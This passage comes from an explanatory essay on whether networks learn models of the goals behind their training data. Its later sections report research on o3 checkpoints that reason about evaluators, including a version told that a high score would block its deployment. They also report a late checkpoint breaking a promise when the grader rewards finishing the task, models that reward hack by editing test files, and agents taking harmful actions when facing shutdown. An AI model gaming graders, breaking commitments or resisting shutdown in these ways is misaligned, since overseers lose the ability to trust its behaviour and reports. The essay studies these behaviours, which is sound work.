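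The formula fit the networks' behaviour closely with only three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these numbers from some combinations of training time and number of tasks, and tested them on others as well. Across 72 maps of network behaviour, which varied in network width, context length and task size, the formula matched the networks' predictions with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 in the urn tasks.

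The formula also explains why some networks learn to generalise and later return to memorising. Early in training, the complexity penalty outweighs the small amount of evidence, so the generalising predictor dominates. But the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower training loss, so with a moderate number of tasks the evidence eventually outweighs the penalty. With α at 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would make the return take four times as long. The return also takes longer with more tasks, and may never happen if the two predictors make almost the same forecasts. Contrary to Raventós and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly move towards memorising even when the number of tasks is high, although the slowest returns came later than the formula predicts.

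Wider networks memorised more, which appeared in the fitted formula as a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. If the pattern holds for much larger models, they could learn a goal model with a long planner, but they could also learn a long table of each designer's habits, which would make a planner less necessary.

These experiments only partly support the premise. Networks favour short descriptions, but the preference is weaker in larger networks and weakens with training. The generalising predictor also models a distribution over tasks, not anyone's goal. A random number generator filled the urns, and a network that has learned how it fills them is like a learner who knows that most tutors set a lot of addition. Wurgaft and colleagues did not include a goal model among the candidates, and their settings contained no goal for it to represent.

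### Which solution forms first

A network may end up with one solution because it is quicker to learn, even if another is shorter. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined this in two-layer transformers. Each training sequence came from one of a fixed set of *Markov chains*, sources in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can count how often each symbol follows another in the sequence so far, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which training chain produced the sequence and use stored probabilities, which needs fewer symbols but fails on new chains.

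Networks trained with fewer than about 94 chains stored them without first learning to count, while those trained with more learned to count first. Near that threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Among 64 networks trained with 94 chains, some learned to count early, while others still hadn't after 50,000 training steps.

Gibson and colleagues argue that the first boundary depends on a race between two circuits. When they slowed the learning of one part of the counting circuit, without changing the network's architecture, the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the chain's identity, the boundary rose about tenfold. A pure description-length account does not easily explain the first result, since slowing a circuit's learning doesn't make its description longer. A goal model could lose a similar race if a table of habits becomes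 a good predictor before the planner is complete.

A second boundary, estimated by extrapolation, lies at roughly 7,000 chains. Between the two boundaries, networks learned to count and later returned to stored chains. Above the second, Gibson and colleagues expect networks to keep counting indefinitely, probably because they lack the capacity to store and retrieve so many chains. If so, memorising would fail even with unlimited training, whereas in the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues it eventually prevails if its training loss is lower.

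The study also found how the networks identified a stored chain. One layer averaged information from the whole sequence into a single vector, which later parts of the network used to predict the next symbol. When the researchers replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the predictions followed the other chain. So these networks had an internal variable for the source of their data that affected their predictions, but it worked like the label "source 3" in the example of the school's tutors rather than like a goal.

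### Boards made by rules and boards that only look like them

Urns and Markov chains have little structure to discover. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network learns the rules behind its tasks or only the statistical patterns those rules produce. (This Kumar is not Garrabrant's co-author.) Each task was a hidden pattern of red and blue tiles on a 7 × 7 board. The player started with one red tile and had to find the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. A short set of rules generated each pattern as a chain, a tree or a loop.

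For comparison, the researchers made boards with similar statistics without using such rules. They trained a small network to predict any tile on a rule-made board from the others, which it did with about 99% accuracy. They then started from random boards and recoloured one tile at a time according to that network's probabilities, going over each board 20 times. The resulting boards did not differ significantly from the rule-made ones in their balance of red and blue, or in how often neighbouring pairs and triples of tiles had the same colour.

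The researchers trained a separate recurrent network on each kind of board, by trial and error, for a million episodes. They also tested 50 people, half on each kind, with 24 boards per person and no prior training. People did better on the rule-made boards, and the networks did better on the imitations. On boards with a chain, people who had found its direction followed it without mistakes, while the networks still tried tiles to the side. On rule-made boards, people's success rate was higher in the second half of a board, as expected if they first identified the rule and then used it, while the networks' success rate fell.

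People also did better overall, so the networks might have just been worse learners. To check this, Kumar and colleagues gave the networks convolutional layers, which make it easier to use the positions of neighbouring tiles. These networks did better than people on the imitations but still did worse on the rule-made boards.

This is evidence against the premise, because the rules were a much shorter description of the boards than the patterns the networks used. It is not very strong evidence about current models, since the networks had only 120 memory cells and learned from rewards instead of log loss. Feder and Urbanke's larger transformers also found hidden structure that smaller ones had missed. Kumar and colleagues say only that each architecture has its own biases, and that other networks might learn the rules.

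The imitation boards also show a difficulty with matching. They differed from the originals only because the copying was imperfect. The probabilities of each tile given all the others normally determine the whole distribution of boards, so the imitations should have had the same distribution as the originals if the small network had learned those probabilities perfectly and the recolouring had run long enough for the random starting colours to stop mattering.

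### What human descriptions add

A follow-up, *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022), used boards that people had made. Participants took turns choosing the colour of one covered tile on a 4 × 4 board, aiming for a board that a "very simple rule" could have generated. The 500 most common results formed the human boards, and a network made matching imitations as before. An agent trained only on the human boards still did better on the imitations, while people again did better on the human boards.

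The researchers then trained agents to predict a description of the hidden board while they played. People provided some of the descriptions, using ideas such as lines, letters and a "U shape". Others came from a template that listed the row and column of every red tile. Others were programs for drawing each board, written either in basic commands alone or with reusable routines. DreamCoder, a system that writes programs, had created the routines from steps that recurred in its earlier programs.

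| What the agent predicted while playing | Boards it did better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Imitations |
| The colour of every tile | No significant difference |
| Template text listing the red tiles | Imitations |
| People's descriptions | Human boards |
| Programs in basic commands | No significant difference |
| Programs with reusable routines | Human boards |

The two kinds of description that reversed the preference were also shorter than their literal counterparts, and boards that people could describe briefly tended to have short programs with reusable routines. So short descriptions of the boards existed, but the agents made little use of them until they got the right concepts from outside the tasks. This fits the earlier point that a planner's length depends on what the learner already knows.

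The people who made the boards were all trying to make each board look as if it followed a simple rule. Because they shared this aim, an agent could learn what such boards look like without inferring anyone's purpose.

### Skill and goals in networks that predict behaviour

There is better evidence that networks infer hidden facts about people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online chess games, which contained the moves but nothing about the players. Karvonen then used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations, to tell whether the player with the white pieces was weak (an Elo rating below 1550) or strong (above 2050). The probe was right 90.5% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained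 network with random weights was right 69.3% of the time, so training the network eliminated more than two-thirds of the probe's errors.

To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players. Adding this difference to the network's activations raised its win rate against a chess program's easiest setting from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Random opening moves look like the work of weak players, so the network had probably been predicting bad moves to follow. From the normal starting position, adding the difference raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, but subtracting it lowered the win rate to 11.9%.

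A player's skill, like a goal, is a hidden fact about the source that helps predict what comes next. In a goal model, however, skill belongs to the planner, because it determines how well a player pursues a goal. Nearly all chess players want to win. Since the goal hardly varies between games, knowing it would save almost no bits, and a network would gain almost nothing by keeping a variable for it.

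*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied how the chess network Maia-2 imitates players of different strengths. Maia-2 receives the player's rating as an input, so it doesn't need to infer it. The study used positions where the network blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating group from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network therefore seems to keep the same chess knowledge for all players and vary how it uses that knowledge. This takes fewer bits than a separate model for every rating, and sharing one planner between many tutors would save bits in the same way.

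The closest test of goals themselves is in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025), which trained a transformer to predict the moves of agents on a 7 × 7 grid with walls and eight coloured cells. Each agent pursued a series of subgoals, each of which was to visit a certain pair of colours in order. The transformer received the agents' observations and actions, but no rewards or subgoal labels. The positions of the coloured cells and walls changed in every episode, so the same subgoal required different moves each time.

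Linear probes could partly recover the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations. Their accuracy rose from 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle, compared with 25% for guessing among the four subgoals. Perfect accuracy is probably impossible, since an agent that has just started on a new subgoal has given little evidence of where it is going. The probes assigned more probability to the correct subgoal as the agent moved.

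For each subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a small linear change to the network's activations that made the network act as if it were pursuing that subgoal. When they applied these changes in sequence, the network had a high success rate on longer tasks with subgoals in orders that had never occurred in its training. The changes worked best in the middle layers. But the researchers trained them using subgoal labels, so some of the information about the subgoals may have come from that training.

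A second method, which needed no labels, added another network that learned to steer the first using only recorded behaviour. In a version of the task with a simulated four-legged robot, it found internal codes that sent the robot to particular colours. Applying the code for one colour partway through a run raised the rate of reaching that colour from 23% to 36%, in layouts other than the ones the code came from. For a pair of colours that had never followed each other in training, success rose from 10% to 24%. These effects are modest, but a code that stood only for a fixed series of movements would not have worked in other layouts.

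This is good evidence that a network can learn a variable for someone's goal just by predicting behaviour. It doesn't quite settle the question about task designers, because the agents pursued their goals by moving rather than by setting tasks, and a colour on the grid is a much simpler goal than a pupil's understanding. New layouts were also part of normal training, so the network had plenty of practice adapting to them. The experiment didn't include a comparison with agents whose movements had similar statistics but that had no goal.

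### An experiment with matched task streams

None of these studies trained networks both on tasks that a designer chose for a purpose and on closely matched tasks from a generator that had no purpose. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run with simulated tutors.

Each tutor would want the pupil to master some of the four kinds of arithmetic, and would usually set tasks of whichever of those kinds the pupil was worst at. Circumstances would sometimes change, for example if the school dropped a kind from the test or the pupil forgot a skill. The stream would include a notice of each change, and the tutor would respond in a way that served the goal.

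The comparison streams are harder to design, because if they matched the tutors' streams in every respect, networks trained on the two could not differ systematically. The comparison generators should therefore copy the tutors in ordinary circumstances and differ only in how they respond to changes. Suppose a program copies each tutor's habits. When something changes, the program starts to favour a new kind of exercise, as the tutor would, but the researchers have picked that kind at random, once for each program and type of change. Once a network has been trained on enough examples of a program's response to a change, it can predict that response as well as a tutor's. But no goal links one response to another, so the network can predict them only by storing each one.

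The main test would use combinations of tutor and change that the researchers had left out of training. For instance, tutors who want subtraction and division might never have met a school that drops division. If tutors set the new favourite 94% of the time and each other kind 2%, as in the break-even example, the average loss on the next exercise would depend on what the network had learned:

| What the network predicts after the change | Average loss |
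|---|---|
| The correct new favourite | 0.42 bits |
| Some new favourite, but not which | 1.7 bits |
| The old favourite, with full confidence | 5.5 bits |

For the random programs, no network should average less than 1.7 bits on the combinations left out of training. If one did, something else in the stream would be revealing the answer.

A low loss on the tutors' streams could still come from a short rule such as "when the school drops one kind, expect the others". A stricter test would leave out a whole type of change, such as the arrival of calculators. The network would need information about what calculators do, which it could get from streams in which pupils use them but their tutors haven't been told, so the streams contain no tutor's response to them.

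The researchers would also probe the networks for the tutor's goal. They would need an untrained network for comparison, given Karvonen's 69.3%. They should test how well the goal can be recovered from simple counts of past exercises, since a tutor who wants subtraction will have set a lot of it. Even a very accurate probe wouldn't show that a network represents a goal, because a network trained on the random programs would probably have a variable for which program it was dealing with. The researchers could distinguish a goal from such a variable by applying the overwriting test described earlier just before an unfamiliar change.

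Another method comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which fits a trained model to many small artificial datasets and examines how it extrapolates from each. A model that predicted planetary orbits accurately showed little tendency to extrapolate in line with Newton's laws. For the tutors, researchers could fine-tune the network on a few exercises that follow a new kind of change, then check whether its other forecasts shift as a tutor's goal would imply.

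Each version of the experiment would need many runs with different starting weights, since Gibson and colleagues found that identical set-ups can end in different solutions. It would also need tests throughout training, because a network might learn a goal model and later replace it with stored habits. Varying the number of tutors would be most informative, since a shared planner saves more bits when there are more tutors. If training finds short descriptions, the loss after unfamiliar changes should fall towards 0.42 bits as the number of tutors grows, at least in networks that can't store every tutor's habits.

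## Whether language models track what their graders and developers want

Most of the networks described so far learned only from their tasks. But commercial language models have already learned a great deal about people from human writing before developers start setting them tasks, so a planner adds few bits. Much of their later training also doesn't reward prediction. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, another model that marks answers, or a person.

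That process doesn't measure how well the language model predicts its next task. A model of the grader helps there by raising scores, not by shortening a code. The two benefits are related, since a single rule such as "work out what the grader checks, then do that" could replace a separate habit for each kind of task, much as one goal replaced 64 rows of a table. But results about scores are only indirect evidence about compression. They are more direct evidence of whether a language model has a variable for what its grader or developer wants, and whether that variable guides its behaviour.

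Ordinary behaviour can't settle either question, because a model that tries to write working code and one that tries to pass the grader's tests will usually submit the same programs. Researchers have therefore tried reading what models write while they reason and changing what models believe about the grader.

### Reasoning about graders during one training run

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines this reasoning in versions of OpenAI's 2025 model o3. In tabletop games, *metagaming* means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt.

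They studied a stretch of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. The model became more likely to explicitly recognise that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although this stretch of training included no tasks of that kind, and stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by an automated monitor, rose on both kinds of test.

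Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, though it does give a model more chances to mention a grader. In one test, the model has to log readings that exceed a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify them. The share of responses containing metagaming rose steadily during training, while the amount of reasoning per response stayed about the same.

The model also responded to the consequences of its score, not just to the word "test". On questions it knew were an evaluation, the researchers told it in one version that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other that scoring below the threshold would. Over training, it reasoned more about being evaluated only in the version where a high score blocked deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly.

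As training went on, the model also used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario. On five of the tests, it used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more than "OpenAI", usually in connection with evaluation, deception or alignment. The model seems to have a general concept of an overseer, which it applies in many settings under different names.

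The link to behaviour is less clear. In a test where the model is asked to give a safety board a copy of its private survey answers, it considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn reward, yet its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the written reasoning doesn't directly show why the model took those actions. They also compared the model at the end of this stretch with the released model, which had been through alignment training. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% of responses on an impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% on the falsified readings. They can't yet tell whether the larger drop reflects better motives or only the model writing down less of its reasoning.

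### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The paper measures this by changing those beliefs and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt may not change what a capable model believes the grader wants, because the model may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users over the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward it for doing so. Højmark and colleagues therefore tried to change the belief through training. They had a language model write thousands of memos, news articles, papers and other documents set in a world where the preference was real, then fine-tuned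 the model under study on them. The documents describe only what the grader and other parties want. They never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model could then simply imitate that system.

The preferences mostly concerned harmless choices of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a list comprehension. The documents covered the grader, users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and European Union law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model.

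In early trials, each model read about one party at a time. The researchers had trained some models to please a particular party, so they knew what the method ought to find, but behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' reasoning showed that they took one party's wishes as evidence of another's. For example, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and switched to comprehensions.

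The final method sets two parties against each other. Two copies of the same model read matched sets of documents, about 9,200 for each copy. In one copy's documents the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them.

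This contrast distinguishes a model that has a variable for the grader's wishes from one that has only fixed habits. A model that always writes comprehensions because they once scored well will write them in both copies, so its gap is zero. The gap is also zero for a model that gives equal weight to every preference it has read about, because each copy has read one preference for each style. A model can produce a positive gap only if it tracks which preference is the grader's and gives that preference more weight.

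A gap could also arise if the documents about the grader were more believable or memorable than the rest. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents for length, number and tone, but they can't rule this out. Such a difference would affect the size of a single gap more than a comparison between two versions of a model given the same documents.

The method resembles the proposed test for tutors, in which a message from the school should change what a goal model predicts. It is easier to pass in one respect, because the documents name the preferred style. A model can follow the rule "do whatever the grader is said to like" without a planner, just as a learner could expect whatever topic the school's notice named. A harder version would describe only the grader's aim. If the model read only that the grader now favours the shortest programs, and it reasons from that aim, it should write more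 comprehensions without being told that the grader likes them.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of coding tasks, however, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think its training hadn't fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader, but note that the gaps had moved in the users' favour.

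### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from the training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, three style choices and both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour against each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little.

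So the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they read about anyone. The researchers also found that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning, which gave later checkpoints more chance to recall them, explained the rise. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but smaller and less certain on two other sets the researchers had used to check the method.

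The promise task also tests honesty, a more serious matter than style. The model has to complete a coding assignment that requires a certain editing tool, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish the assignment only by breaking its promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands that the task be finished.

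| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds | Information per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 | 0.02 bits |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 | 0.50 bits |

The last column applies the earlier measure of mutual information to the model's own behaviour. If both sets of documents are equally likely, knowing which set the late checkpoint read gives, on average, half a bit of information about each choice to keep or break its promise. For the early checkpoint, it gives almost no information.

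The late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so its high rate afterward is not evidence that the documents taught it to break them. The large change came from documents in which the grader rewards honesty. The early checkpoint also broke promises often before fine-tuning, and both sets of documents lowered its rate, probably because both kept mentioning honesty. The main change during training was therefore how much the model's honesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

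In one transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its promise, and broke the promise. It evidently had information about what both the leadership and the grader wanted, and acted on the grader's preference. In a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, the gap between the two beliefs was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

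These results all come from a single training run, without the safety training that a released model receives. Most of the tasks were short, and each rate comes from one fine-tuned copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method and heavily overlapping documents, the final rates were within 4 percentage points of each other, a far smaller spread than the differences for the late checkpoint.

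### Habits or flexible pursuit of reward

Much of what language models do looks less purposeful than this. Reinforcement learning can also instil habits that persist after they stop serving any purpose. Suppose a grader gave higher marks to answers that ended with a summary, and a model learned to add one every time. If a user then explains that the summaries are a waste of time, the model may agree, explain the objection well, and still end its reply with a summary. If it were trying to satisfy the user, or a grader that cared about the user, it would have left the summary out.

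A model that tracks its grader's wishes adjusts its behaviour to new evidence about what will earn a reward, unlike one that follows a fixed rule. Description length suggests when to expect each. If the same behaviour scores well with every grader, a fixed rule is shorter to describe than a representation of the grader's wishes and a way of acting on them. The longer description is worthwhile when the best-scoring behaviour differs from task to task and the model can work it out from the context. This is true of coding tasks with different hidden tests, but mostly not of the tone of a friendly reply. One model could easily have fixed stylistic habits in conversation and adapt to the grader on tasks that look like exams.

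If so, results from coding tests may reveal little about everyday use. Højmark and colleagues accept this in principle. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and chose coding because they expected the effect to be strongest there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found little explicit metagaming in ordinary use. After checking flagged cases by hand, they confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool, Codex, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. Those figures exclude any influence of the grader that doesn't appear in written reasoning.

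The most useful evidence on this dispute comes from models that *reward hack*, meaning they get a high score without doing the intended task. Redwood Research trained two models on coding problems that a program scored by running tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. They may have learned only to find the test file and change it. If so, we would not expect them to build lists the way the grader prefers.

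Højmark and colleagues compared each of these models with its original version on short Python tasks, looking at whether it chose comprehensions or loops. The table shows the average gap in the grader's favour over the other three parties.

| Model | Original version | After learning to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models were responding to something more general than that earlier behaviour. The other two style choices showed the same trend, and the gaps were also mostly larger on other coding tasks, though not for Kimi K2.5 on the promise task. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalized its training more. Kimi's 15 points are harder to interpret. It may have learned mainly a habit, or the documents may have suited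 it badly because they described OpenAI's graders and Kimi comes from another company.

Some evidence also comes from inside a network. In a report cited by Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that the internal activations of its model Claude Fable 5 differ between tasks with more and less exploitable scoring, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the activations away from the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This experiment resembles those that overwrote a network's belief about a hidden process, and its result suggests that the model was using its representation of the grader to earn reward.

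Another objection is that reasoning about where a prompt came from is ordinary inference. Language models have always had to guess who or what produced a text in order to predict it, and a prompt doesn't come with rules for where the scenario ends. If someone asks for a program and plans to test it, thinking about those tests may just be thinking about what counts as a good program. Whether this is metagaming depends on what the prompt's writer had in mind, which the model can only guess by reasoning about something outside the scenario. The rise from 2% to 20.6% might then mean that o3 became better at recognising where prompts come from, with no change in what it was trying to do.

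Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree with part of this. They write that metagaming is a kind of reasoning that is useful for many purposes and isn't harmful in itself. They also looked for signs that the model had taken on a malicious character and found none. Their definition excludes cases where the scenario itself supplies all the available information about feedback. One of their examples is a model reasoning about hidden tests. They worry about generalisation, since a model that behaves well mainly because it predicts that someone will check may behave differently where it predicts no check.

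The objection is convincing against the evidence from written reasoning, because a model can infer that a grader exists without caring about its approval. It is weaker against the contrast experiments, where both copies of the model face the same tasks and can draw the same conclusions about where those tasks came from. The copies differ in what they have learned about each party's preferences, and the late checkpoint's behaviour followed the grader's preferences.

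Researchers could use the same contrast to find out which behaviours are habits. One set of documents could report that graders penalise closing summaries and users like them, and the other set could report the reverse. If both copies add summaries equally often, the summaries are probably a habit. However, fine-tuned models sometimes fail to recall the documents while working on a task, which could also explain equal rates. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the measurement became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

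### What the developers want

A model that tracked its developers' wishes could extend them to situations that its training never covered. It would need to know why the developers wanted the behaviour they trained, which examples of the behaviour often don't reveal. A study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, led by Chloe Li, shows how much the reason can matter. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the researchers trained two identical models on the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese but not Brie de Meaux. Before this training, one model had read documents that explained the preferences by pro-American values, and the other had read documents that explained them by affordability.

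The first model favoured pro-American policy positions, and the second preferred accessible products even in areas as remote as art and fashion. The cheese examples fit both purposes equally well, just as a tutor's exercises can fit two different goals, and the documents worked like a prior that favoured one of them. This happened only when the documents presented the preferences as a consequence of the values; it wasn't enough for both to appear in the training data.

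The researchers also tested whether the method makes models safer. In scenarios where an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down, training on text about the reasons for its intended values before fine-tuning cut the average rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. They did not test whether the benefit lasts through reinforcement learning. The promise experiment gives some reason for doubt, since the late o3 checkpoint could recall what its developers wanted and still follow the grader.

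In both sets of experiments, the researchers supplied the wishes in documents. The models could use this information, but they didn't have to infer it from a stream of tasks.
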